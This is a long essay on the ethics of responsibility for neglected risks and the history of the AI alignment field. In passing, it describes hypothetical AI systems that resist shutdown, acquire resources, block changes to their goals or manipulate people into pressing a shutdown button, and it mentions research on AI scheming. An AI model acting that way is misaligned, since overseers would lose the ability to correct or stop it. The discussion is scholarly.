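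A blog post on the book, *The Vulnerability Principle*, breaks the relationship into four parts: who is in danger, what threatens them, who could help, and what power that person has to help. Although this resembles the capacity principle, a person's responsibility can differ under the two. If three lifeguards are already running towards the river, the child depends much less on the strong swimmer, even though he can swim as well as before.

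Obler and Goodin (1986), in *Defending the Welfare State*, debated whether duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family. Obler doubted that they do, and his doubts seem reasonable. A mother owes more to her own child than to an equally helpless child she is looking after for an hour, presumably partly because she and her own child have a history together.

Goodin's principle has a different weakness when a risk has no owner. People depend on a fire brigade because their city has told it to put out fires. Before anyone has that job, they depend a little on everybody and not much on anyone in particular. The blog post also limits the duty to people who are already under threat, so we must rescue a child floundering in a lake but needn't rush to warn one walking quietly beside it. For most of the time that a risk goes unowned, its future victims are like the child beside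 the lake. Goodin does suggest in passing that future generations count as vulnerable, which would require a broader reading.

### Weighing several connections

In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), Miller stopped looking for a single principle. He argued that people can be connected to a bad situation by having caused it, being to blame for it, being able to fix it, or belonging to the same community as the victims. By 2007 he had also included benefiting from the situation and being responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it, like a shopkeeper whose better bread puts a rival out of business.

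When there is only one connection, it can be enough to decide who should act. A hiker who finds an injured stranger miles from the nearest road has to help because nobody else can. When several people are connected in different ways, we have to compare how strong the connections are. At the river, most people would probably send in the good swimmer first and deal later with the man who knocked the child in.

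The main advantage of Miller's theory is that somebody nearly always has a duty to act, even when the people who caused the problem are dead or helpless. The main objection is that the theory gives the connections no fixed weights, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about who must act. Brooks adds in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that a state could cause suffering abroad, be to blame for it, and still escape the duty to put it right because some other state had a stronger connection. He also points out that no international mechanism makes the responsible state help or the guilty one answer for what it did.

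Vague weights also make it easier to cheat. Miller observes that governments negotiating over the climate tend to choose whichever principle of justice suits them best. He doesn't think this is merely hypocrisy, because a government that argues from principle at all has already given up the position it might like most, that everyone else should act while it does nothing.

### Everyone who takes part

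So many people contribute to some harms that looking for the one responsible seems pointless. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes girls of 13 or 14 who make clothes in sweatshops, working ten to sixteen hours a day in peak season, in hot rooms with blocked exits. The factory owner says that competitors would undercut him if he paid more. The exporter is under pressure from the retailer, and the retailer doesn't own the factory. One American department store, J.C. Penney, had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. The local government fears that stricter rules would drive investors away.

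Young accepts that some of these people are guilty in the ordinary sense, such as managers who have workers beaten. But she thinks punishing them leaves the system much as it was, since two new factories are likely to open for each one that closes. Under her alternative, the "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, including people who buy the clothes. This responsibility is mainly about the future and doesn't imply guilt. People can only meet it by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying cheap shirts changes very little.

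She also has a practical reason for not blaming people. When people feel accused, they look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and in a long supply chain they can easily find both. An executive might be more willing to help change a system if nobody is blaming him for it.

If everyone is responsible, each person needs some way to decide how much to do. A longer version of the paper, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), began to work this out, and Young's unfinished last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, describes four considerations:

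- **Power:** how much influence someone has over the process. A large retailer has more than a shopper.
- **Privilege:** how easily someone could change their habits. A wealthy customer can pay more for a shirt without much trouble.
- **Interest:** how much someone stands to gain from change. Young therefore thinks the workers share the responsibility too, though they may need outside support to act on it.
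- **Collective ability:** whether someone belongs to a group that could press for change, such as a union or a university that buys clothing in bulk.

A common worry is that this asks too much, because most of us take part in dozens of harmful processes. Young replies that people have some discretion over what they take on, though others may criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless. This is humane, but it can bring back Miller's trap, since each person can find a reason to work on something else.

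A second objection is that Young gives up on blame too soon. She thought that to hold someone liable we must show that the harm would have been smaller without them. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reply that law and legal theory often don't require this. Suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, when any five could have moved it. No single person's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to hold none of them liable. Barry and Macdonald would hold people liable if they contributed to a harm they could have foreseen and could have avoided without great sacrifice. They also think people may have to try to find out what they are contributing to, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

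### Strangers who fail to organise

In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagines seven strangers in a subway car. One of them attacks another and begins to strangle him. Any two or three of the other five could stop the attack without much danger, but they all sit and watch. Although the onlookers did nothing to cause the attack, Held argues that we can blame them as a group because it was obvious what they should do together.

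In another of Held's examples, three passers-by find a man trapped under the wreckage of a building. They can't agree on how to free him, and he dies while they argue. Held blames them for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide, but not for failing to choose the right method, since it wasn't obvious which one was right.

Held later took the view that responsibility in a random gathering is divided among its members, which helps answer the objection that a group that doesn't exist can't have failed to do anything. It also allows us to excuse a passenger who shouted at the others to help and got no response. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that strangers can be to blame if they had the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He thinks this knowledge matters more than whether they were organised.

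Unowned risks usually resemble the collapsed building more than the subway car. People who believed in 2000 that AI was dangerous didn't know how to make an AI system safe, so Schmid's condition excuses them for not doing it. But they could have known that someone needed to work out what to do. Held's argument suggests they had a duty at least to find each other, provided they had some way of getting in touch.

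### A company and the strangers it might harm

Suppose a company is training an AI model. If the model behaves in a way its makers don't intend, it could seriously harm people in countries where the company has no customers. No law covers this kind of failure. Three rivals are training similar models, and one of them has a better method for finding dangerous behaviour.

| Reason for having a duty | Who has it | What makes this difficult |
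|---|---|---|
| Creating the danger | The company | It may not know how to make the model safe |
| Being able to help | The company, its government and the rival with the better method | Helping may be costly, especially for the rival |
| Having others depend on you | The company, and anyone else who could stop it | The strangers don't know whom they depend on |
| Several connections, weighed together | Probably the company, then its government | Nobody has agreed the weights |
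| Taking part in the process | Also investors, suppliers, staff, customers and even the strangers | Each person's part is small |
| Failing to organise | All four companies and the researchers who understand the danger | They may not know what to organise for |

All the principles about particular people and their connections give the company a duty, so we can tell it to act without first settling the philosophy. The company is creating the danger, it can stop, and the strangers depend on its choices. Its best excuse is that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Barry and Macdonald's rock example partly rebuts this, since someone who helps push the rock is still liable even if nine others are pushing too. But the example doesn't cover a company that sincerely thinks its own model will be safer than the one that would replace it.

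The principles disagree more if the company doesn't do its duty. The rival with the better method may well have a duty to share it if responsibility depends on ability, but not if it depends only on who caused the danger. A customer has a duty on Young's view but probably not on the others. Young also gives the strangers some of the responsibility. They have the strongest reason to press for change and may be the only people who will, so this is less unkind than it seems.

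None of this gives the risk an owner. A moral argument can establish that the company ought to act, which is close to the first part of the four-part test, but it doesn't fund a safety team or give an inspector the power to halt the training. The strangers can't vote in the company's country and may not be able to sue there. Moral principles can still help whoever eventually writes a law decide whom it should name.

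They also leave open a question that Miller raises about climate treaties. If some countries refuse to do their share, must the others do exactly what they agreed to, more to make up the shortfall, or less because the arrangement is no longer fair? Most people would probably say that one's share is limited, but the next answer is that it isn't.

### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of heroic responsibility in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online. Some girls at the school are being bullied, and Harry's friend Hermione thinks she has done her part once she has told a teacher. Harry disagrees, and says heroic responsibility means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In his view, telling the teacher doesn't make it the teacher's problem, neither following the rules nor trying your best is an excuse, and Hermione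 has to keep going until the girls are safe. By this standard, the students who reported the seizure in Darley and Latané's experiment still had to check that somebody was helping the victim.

Admirers of the idea often cite E. D. Morel. He joined the Liverpool shipping firm Elder Dempster as a clerk in 1891. The firm carried cargo to and from the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his private possession. Around the end of the decade, Morel noticed that ships came back full of valuable rubber and ivory but mostly took out guns, ammunition and other goods that couldn't have paid for it. He concluded that soldiers were forcing people to collect the rubber. His job didn't include checking whether the Congo's trade was moral. He left the firm in 1901, wrote about the Congo more or less full time, and helped to found the Congo Reform Association in 1904. In 1908 the Belgian state took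 the territory from the king.

Morel could not govern the Congo himself, and he succeeded only by getting governments to act. Belgian rule was flawed too, and forced labour continued in various forms. Morel, like the experts in Clarke and Eddy's book, was also chosen as an example because he turned out to be right. Clerks who resigned over a mistaken reading of the accounts are harder to find in histories.

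Taken literally, Harry's definition is impossible to live by. The world has countless problems that nobody is going to solve, and they can't all be one person's fault. Defenders usually reply that heroic responsibility means taking on every part of a problem you have chosen, not every problem there is. For example, a junior employee in a legal department might notice that an urgent matter is passing from desk to desk. If she chose to deal with it, heroic responsibility would mean going to each department head and getting them to agree on who will handle it, then checking whether that person did, and going to the chief executive if not.

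This makes the idea much more reasonable, but less useful for deciding who ought to act. If people choose their problems, then nobody has done wrong by not choosing alignment or asteroids, and a risk that nobody chooses remains no one's responsibility. Heroic responsibility is about how far someone should go after volunteering, so we still need something like the principles of cause, ability and dependence to decide who should volunteer.

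### Burnout, guilt and supporting roles

The essay *On Responsibility* explains why someone might be drawn to the stronger version. Ten friends need to catch a bus at 10:05. Arnold proposes meeting at 10:00. Bianca expects somebody to be late and suggests 9:45, but Arnold replies that each person is responsible for being on time. Even if he is right, knowing whom to blame won't get a late friend onto the bus. The writer became suspicious of responsibility as an excuse for letting bad things happen, and spent a few years feeling responsible for almost everything.

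Feeling responsible for everything went badly for the writer, who found it hard ever to relax. When everyone feels this way, people duplicate each other's work. Taking responsibility for what other adults do can also be patronising and can turn into manipulation. The writer now prefers to leave some things entirely to others, to make sure everyone knows who is in charge of what, and to take "backup responsibility" where it takes little effort, such as bringing a spare cable to someone else's talk.

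Skyler Crossman raised similar doubts in *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech to people who admire heroic responsibility. Crossman disputes both halves of the saying that "somebody has to and no one else will". Often nobody has to act, because the problem is minor, such as a badly organised book review. Even when people are dying, as about 1.8 do every second, Crossman would rather say that we choose to help than that we must, and connects the habit of saying "must" with burnout. Crossman also argues that somebody else often will act, and gives the example of volunteers who let researchers infect them with dysentery to help test treatments. They did a good thing, but others would have taken their places.

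Asking whether somebody else will act doesn't settle the matter, because the drivers going round the fallen tree ask themselves the same thing. Crossman advises stopping to ask how you know somebody else will, which works if you can find out. You can fairly easily learn whether a trial has enough volunteers. With a new risk, finding out may take months, but that is a short time compared with a career.

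A more serious objection is that heroic responsibility can cause guilt. One critic recalls a friend who was threatening suicide and blaming the critic for not helping enough. Heroic responsibility was harmful there, because the critic needed to accept that the friend's life was not the critic's to fix. Defenders reply that people take on heroic responsibility for an outcome they care about, and that nobody can impose it on someone else. That seems to be the best version of the idea, but the critic could fairly answer that Harry's definition does not include this limit, and that he is pressing it on Hermione when he gives it.

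Some people also dislike the suggestion that everyone should try to be the hero. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, wrote a popular defence of sidekicks, pointing out that Frodo needed Samwise and that people who mainly want to support others are already valuable. Trying to turn them into ambitious strategists is unkind and wastes what they are good at. Her case is strong for work on a risk, because a problem that takes several hundred people can't be solved if all of them are leaders and nobody runs the office.

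People usually reply that the best assistants take heroic responsibility for their own tasks, so that the person in charge doesn't have to check them. Employers may not always welcome this, because an assistant who investigates why a task keeps failing can easily embarrass the manager who was supposed to be doing it, or even uncover fraud, and the manager may stop the investigation.

### Wei Dai's objection

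In 2026 Wei Dai raised a different objection, that heroic responsibility is dangerous when it works. Several AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than people. Dai argues that they are forcing this on everyone else "without consent or political legitimacy", and that each thinks, or at least says, that trying to save the world justifies it. He believes heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea reached independently, has contributed to this. Heroic responsibility would also seem to justify a chief executive in resisting a board he thinks is getting in the way of the mission, as Sam Altman might have thought when OpenAI's board tried to remove him.

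One answer is that the leaders of these companies are mostly seeking power, which is different from taking responsibility. Someone who feels responsible for a problem tends to keep working on it after it goes out of fashion and to turn down money or influence that wouldn't help solve it, while someone who wants power moves to whichever problem offers the largest reward. On this view, people who want to improve some part of the world usually look for a limited power suited to the job, as an inventor or engineer does, rather than billions of dollars they could use for anything.

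Dai doubts that this distinction helps much. If power corrupts most people whatever their motives, it may not matter why they wanted it. He also points out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, originally proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If even he misapplied the idea, others probably will too.

Other defenders say that the idea never permitted lying, violence or breaking promises, so anyone who does these things in its name has misunderstood it. Yudkowsky has indeed written a good deal about keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high. But Dai has less dramatic rules in mind, such as getting informed consent, respecting the decision of a board or a judge, and dividing power between institutions. These rules exist because people who are sure they are right are often wrong. Someone who accepts no excuse for failure will find them hard to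 respect just when they are supposed to stop him.

It is hard to know how much harm the idea has done. The founders of AI companies also had ordinary motives, including the prospect of a great deal of money, and they may not think of themselves as following a character in a novel. The signs of a responsible person are also easier to recognise after twenty years than when someone is starting a company. But Dai's argument doesn't depend on the founders being insincere, because a group of sincere people can do a lot of damage if each acts on his own judgement.

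### The unilateralist's curse

In "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give an example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and makes the discovery public by mentioning it at a conference.

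Suppose an act is harmful, any one of ten people could do it alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that somebody does it. In general, if each of N people has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

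| People able to act alone | Chance that someone does the harmful act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or unusually careless. Each person is right nine times out of ten, but the person who most overrates the act decides for everyone. Unlike the players in the volunteer's dilemma, these people don't take the others into account, so a larger group acts too often.

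Bostrom and his colleagues suggest several remedies. The simplest is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may be enough if they disagreed because someone lacked information.

If they can't talk, perhaps because the subject is secret, each can allow for the curse in his own thinking. Someone who wins an auction against many well-informed bidders should suspect that he has paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, someone who finds that he alone wants to release a virus's genetic sequence should suspect that he has overrated the benefits. If ten people each have a 10% chance of error, each would have to cut it to about 1% to bring their combined risk down to 10%, which is hard for people who already think they are being careful.

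The remaining remedy is to defer to the group or to an institution, even if you still think you are right. If any of the ten needs a second person's agreement to act, the chance of the harmful act falls from 65% to 26%. It falls to 7% if three must agree, and to roughly one in 7,000 if a majority of six must agree. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten have read the same mistaken report, they are likely to be wrong together, and voting will help much less.

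"The Unilateralist's Curse" calls the general rule a principle of conformity. The rule also applies to vetoes, so it doesn't simply favour doing nothing. If each of ten people can block something good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 65% chance that somebody will block it.

The obvious objection to the principle is that much progress came from people whose contemporaries thought they were wrong. Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed the principle. It certainly looks like a bad rule for risks that nobody owns. Almost everyone who could have worked on AI alignment in 2000 had decided not to, and someone who deferred to them would have done nothing either.

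But the curse mostly applies to acts that do harm when the person is mistaken. A researcher who works on a risk that turns out to be imaginary has wasted some of his own career, as long as the research doesn't help create the danger. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe may hurt people who had no say. So it is reasonable to let the researcher follow his own judgement but require the company to get somebody else's agreement.

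Morel's campaign falls on the safer side of this line. He drew his conclusion alone, and a false accusation could have done real harm, but he couldn't depose a king on his own. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, to investigate conditions in the Congo, and his report, published the next year, confirmed the abuses. By the time Belgium took over, other people had had several years to debate and investigate Morel's claims and find out whether he was wrong.

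## How AI alignment found its first researchers and became a field

Nobody needs permission to start work on a neglected risk. Yet after one of the most famous scientists of the twentieth century warned about AI, 49 years passed before anyone founded an institute to make advanced AI safe.

### Warnings that nobody took up

In a talk in 1951, Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory of computers, said that at some stage we should expect "machines to take control". The AI researcher David Krueger quotes the remark in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) and asks why so many of his colleagues play down the danger. Norbert Wiener described the alignment problem in 1960. Five years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, pointed out that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, since that is intellectual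 work too. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Burden et al. (2023) quote his conclusion in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*: such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good mentioned the alignment problem only in a subordinate clause and didn't pursue it. He also thought that people needed such a machine soon in order to survive, which probably didn't encourage him to dwell on the problem. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, was blunter in a widely read 1993 essay. He thought the human race might die out if people could neither prevent nor confine such machines, but he didn't work on the problem either.

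All four men had no advanced AI to experiment on, which is a fair excuse for not doing experiments but only a partial one for not doing theory. Burden et al. date the first rigorous work to the 2000s, when writers began to treat an advanced AI as an agent that maximises expected value, and used decision theory and Bayesian statistics to work out what it would do. Both tools existed in 1965, and Good was one of the leading Bayesian statisticians of his time.

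Anyone who took up the subject also risked looking foolish. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, a book about how civilisation might end. Even he put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil on "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. He compared belief in their "singularity", a point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow, to belief in the Rapture.

### Why the task fell to students

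Wei Dai has asked why "a bunch of kids/students" founded the field, rather than people with established credentials. His own history is part of the answer. In 1994, in his first year at college, he read one of Vinge's novels and began to worry about a future AI takeover. He assumed that "plenty of smarter people" would be working on AI safety, though hardly any were, so he went into applied cryptography, which he saw as another way to make the future safer.

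Dai's case is an unusually clear example of diffusion of responsibility outside a laboratory. He believed in the danger and had the right sort of ability, but he left the work to others when almost nobody was doing it. Unlike Darley and Latané's students, who said the other bystanders hadn't influenced them, Dai remembers exactly how the thought of other people influenced him, though he is recalling it some thirty years later.

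Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wasn't surprised that students founded the field. He thinks young people and outsiders usually start new fields, because older people are more attached to existing ideas and have so much more to lose that it outweighs their expertise and resources. Dai disagreed. He said much more established researchers had founded every field that came to mind: cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory.

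Dai's list is weaker than it looks. John von Neumann was established when he and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, but Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his founding paper on computation. Gregory Chaitin was also very young when he helped to invent algorithmic information theory, and Ralph Merkle came up with one of the main ideas of modern cryptography as a student.

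Dai noticed that, unlike AI alignment, the fields on his list began as narrow, mathematical subjects, a difference that probably matters more than age. Other mathematicians can check a theorem without caring whether its author is odd or its subject is useful, which protects the author. The early writers on AI risk had no theorems, so readers had to decide whether to trust them, and a well-known scientist who joined them would have risked his reputation on an argument that nobody could check.

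Ngo also doubts that there is much to explain, since only seven years passed between Vinge's 1993 essay and the first institute. That seems reasonable if we count from Vinge's essay, but it doesn't explain the decades after Turing and Wiener.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He had read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. The institute originally planned to build advanced AI itself, for the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could rewrite itself to gain something close to "absolute physical power over our world", so the outcome would depend on whether it was "friendly", meaning that its actions broadly benefited people. He seems to have believed then that a good enough designer could make it friendly.

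Dai dates Yudkowsky's turn to safety to around 2000, while Burden et al. say it isn't clear when the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. He went on to ask which values a powerful system should have, and proposed that it do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, wherever those wishes agree. He left open how much agreement would be needed.

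Yudkowsky had no degree and no post in AI, so he had little reputation to lose. He did need an income, and two early supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, provided the institute's first funding. Most of his other allies came from internet mailing lists about future technology. The drawback of working independently was that nobody had to approve his original plan, which was to speed AI up. A university would at least have questioned a young scientist who asked it to fund that plan, and Yudkowsky himself later came to see it as dangerous.

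Nick Bostrom was already worried about AI as a doctoral student, but he had to work his way through the academic system before he could found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Oxford gave him a salary, colleagues and the prestige of its name. His discipline probably helped too, since philosophers often argue from strange imaginary cases. In his best-known case, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

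A more modest goal doesn't obviously solve this. If people tell the system to make a million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep building machinery to recount them. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a system reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal.

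These thought experiments helped break a vague fear into questions people could work on. For instance, Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to design a shutdown button. A system that prefers to keep running will try to stop people from pressing the button, while one that prefers to be shut down will try to make them press it. Burden et al. explain that making the system exactly indifferent doesn't work either, because it then has a reason to take huge gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go badly. A computer scientist can find this problem interesting without thinking the world is about to end.

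Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the most popular AI textbook, joined much later and from a much safer position. He began to speak publicly about the danger around 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He called the task "value alignment", and "alignment" gradually replaced "friendly AI" as the usual name. The new name was easier for grant committees to take seriously, because "friendly AI" could suggest a toy robot. In 2016 Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley with $5.6 million from a foundation called Open Philanthropy.

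Russell had a great reputation to lose, but his tenure and his textbook protected most of it. By then others had spent fourteen years working out the arguments and putting up with the ridicule. Established scientists could take the problem on, as Dai's examples suggest, but it was much easier for them once somebody else had started. Young machine-learning researchers risked the most, because they still needed their supervisors' approval.

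### Why machine-learning researchers joined late

Krueger was one of these young researchers. In his 2026 retrospective *Diary of a doomer*, he says that as far as he knows, he was the second person to go into AI largely because they worried about human extinction. In late 2012 he took an online course on neural networks, which convinced him that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away rather than a century. The next year he joined a leading research group in Montreal. He thought the experts there would have good reasons not to worry, look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not have thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

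*Superintelligence* got researchers talking, mainly because it annoyed them. Krueger thinks they discussed its arguments only because the press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. One of his supervisors, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, went on Canadian radio to play down the worries and posted the interview to the group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the argument ran to 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. Bengio thought people had read too much science fiction, and pointed out in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. He has since become one of the most prominent people warning about the danger.

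Krueger was like a student in the smoke experiment who says loudly that there is a fire. But the calm people around him included his teachers, and for years almost everyone he spoke to mocked him. One person raising the alarm may not be enough if he is also the most junior person present.

Krueger had expected more scientists to take up alignment out of curiosity, because it offers the sort of deep open problem they usually love, but hardly any did. Many became interested starting around 2020, when alignment became useful. Language models such as GPT-3 could already do a great deal, but only people with special skills could get them to do it. Companies badly wanted models that did what users asked, and within a few years researchers who had dismissed alignment regarded it as a core technical problem. While attitudes were changing, students at every conference told Krueger that they wanted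 to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time.

Most of these newcomers weren't worried about extinction. Krueger noticed that change in 2021 and 2022, when professors with as much experience as he had, or more, began to ask him what they should do. Others dropped hints first to see how he would react. In 2023 he initiated a short public statement on the risk of extinction, which many of the best-known AI researchers signed. This is probably the closest thing to a fire alarm that alignment has had, because the signatories spoke together and nobody had to look foolish alone. (Krueger is telling a story in which he turns out to have been right, and a sceptical colleague might remember some of it differently.)

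### Donors, forums and training programmes

The few people worried about AI alignment couldn't do much without salaries. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter and to $10 million from Elon Musk for research. Open Philanthropy soon became the main donor. It gave $1.2 million to technical safety work in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 money was a single grant to OpenAI. Its yearly total peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

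One tally of individually listed grants comes to about $764 million up to mid-2026, with almost nothing before 2014 and about $335 million since the start of 2024. It is incomplete, because it leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges. Governments have provided much of the recent money. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that it has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

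Private money made the field possible, but it can disappear quickly. In 2022 the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety projects in about six months. FTX went bankrupt that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to pay money back. Institutes can also close or change direction. Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024, and the same year Yudkowsky's, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned from technical research to communications and policy. No one, including the institutes themselves, had a duty to continue their work.

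Donors also paid for ways to bring new people in. A worried student can now read the forum LessWrong and find out in an afternoon who is working on what, which Dai couldn't easily have done in 1994. Career advisers suggest a next step, and prize competitions pay for good ideas, even from people without credentials. The training programme MATS pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's.

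Forums and training programmes give potential volunteers some reason to think others will join in, and make the first steps much easier.

### A closed community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this system works. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four places where its members develop ideas and pass them on:

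- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a student group to talk about ethics, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student later realises that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the community's moral convictions and factual claims have merged, which makes the factual claims harder for outsiders to evaluate.

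The study's description is convincing, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. By design, it also leaves out neighbouring groups, such as researchers on the present-day harms of AI, so it doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than they are. Young economists also read the same books as each other, learn from the same few people and come to share their assumptions.

Transformer's article gives more specific reasons for concern. In the San Francisco area especially, the people who fund the research, those who do it and those who build the AI systems often know each other well, and some live together or date. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join one leading forum; existing members also have to trust you. Some language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inside of neural networks rediscover methods that language research already has. One group of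 critics compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people to the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

Researchers defend themselves mainly by pointing to how fast AI is advancing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has problems too, including reviewers who hand the work to ChatGPT. Hiring someone you already know is also easier than vetting a stranger.

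Speed is a good reason to publish before peer review, but not to avoid outside critics. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and their typical answers had less to do with speed. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those places, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

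Until recently, most academics thought AI alignment was "very fringe", as Krueger puts it. Because the community was close, people who would have felt ridiculous worrying about it alone could do so among friends. Those friendships now make it harder for members to notice when the group is wrong.

### How many people work on it

| What someone estimated | Figure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical AI safety researchers, 2022 | 300 | Adding up the staff of known organisations |
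| Machine-learning researchers, about 2023 | At least 100,000 | A guess from 30,000 people at one conference |
| OpenAI's team for aligning systems that outdo people, about 2023 | 7, out of 400 employees | A rough estimate from outside the company |
| Full-time AI safety workers, 2025 | 600 technical, 500 other | Adding up the staff of known organisations |

Both totals for AI safety come from Stephen McAleese, who lists the organisations in the field and estimates how many full-time staff each has. The two middle rows come from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on For Our Posterity and show how things stood in 2023. The technical side has roughly doubled since 2022, growing by about 26% a year.

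Growth of 26% a year is fast for a research field but may be too slow for alignment. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares projects by the person-years of effort they needed, and judges AI safety to be harder than steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Based on a guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done, it calls for the field to more than double its growth rate. At the current rate, the 600 technical researchers would become 6,000 in about ten years. Doubling the rate would shorten that to between five and six years.

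These counts depend heavily on who is considered part of the field. Counting by organisation can miss a professor with two students and include employees who mostly make products more pleasant to use. Counting papers would give a very different picture. Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method based on people's ratings, which companies use to train most chatbots. One rough search found 25 preprints about it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but hardly anyone would say that research on controlling superhuman AI grew seventyfold in that time.

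### Whether the work helped

In his 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that the blurred boundary hides how much alignment researchers did to speed up the technology they feared. They had planned to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities. Around 2018 several of them had ideas for supervising systems more capable than people, but they mostly worked on learning from human feedback, first in toy environments and later on language models. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more powerful AI would have done much the same work.

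Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the push towards the much larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He justified it partly by saying that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Others who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, which they thought would make it more honest. ChatGPT grew out of these projects, and after its launch in 2022 many billions of dollars went into AI.

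Paul Christiano, one of the leading researchers, has defended the work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. That is good evidence that the method mattered to users. But the harm depends on how soon somebody else would have used the method, which the raters' preference doesn't show.

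Christiano also argued that if people hold back from easy improvements now, the improvements build up into an "overhang" and arrive later in a dangerous rush, so it may be safer to make them early. Ngo objects that this only works if something else will limit progress later, and safety-minded people kept finding reasons to remove each limit, from weak algorithms to the shortage of visas for AI researchers. People usually assume that starting earlier gets you further, and it seems right to ask anyone who claims the opposite for strong evidence.

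Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, though he doesn't say he is confident that speeding AI up was bad. He blames the community, himself included, for being too afraid to criticise such people. While writing the retrospective, he found that he had once voted down a post on the subject, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

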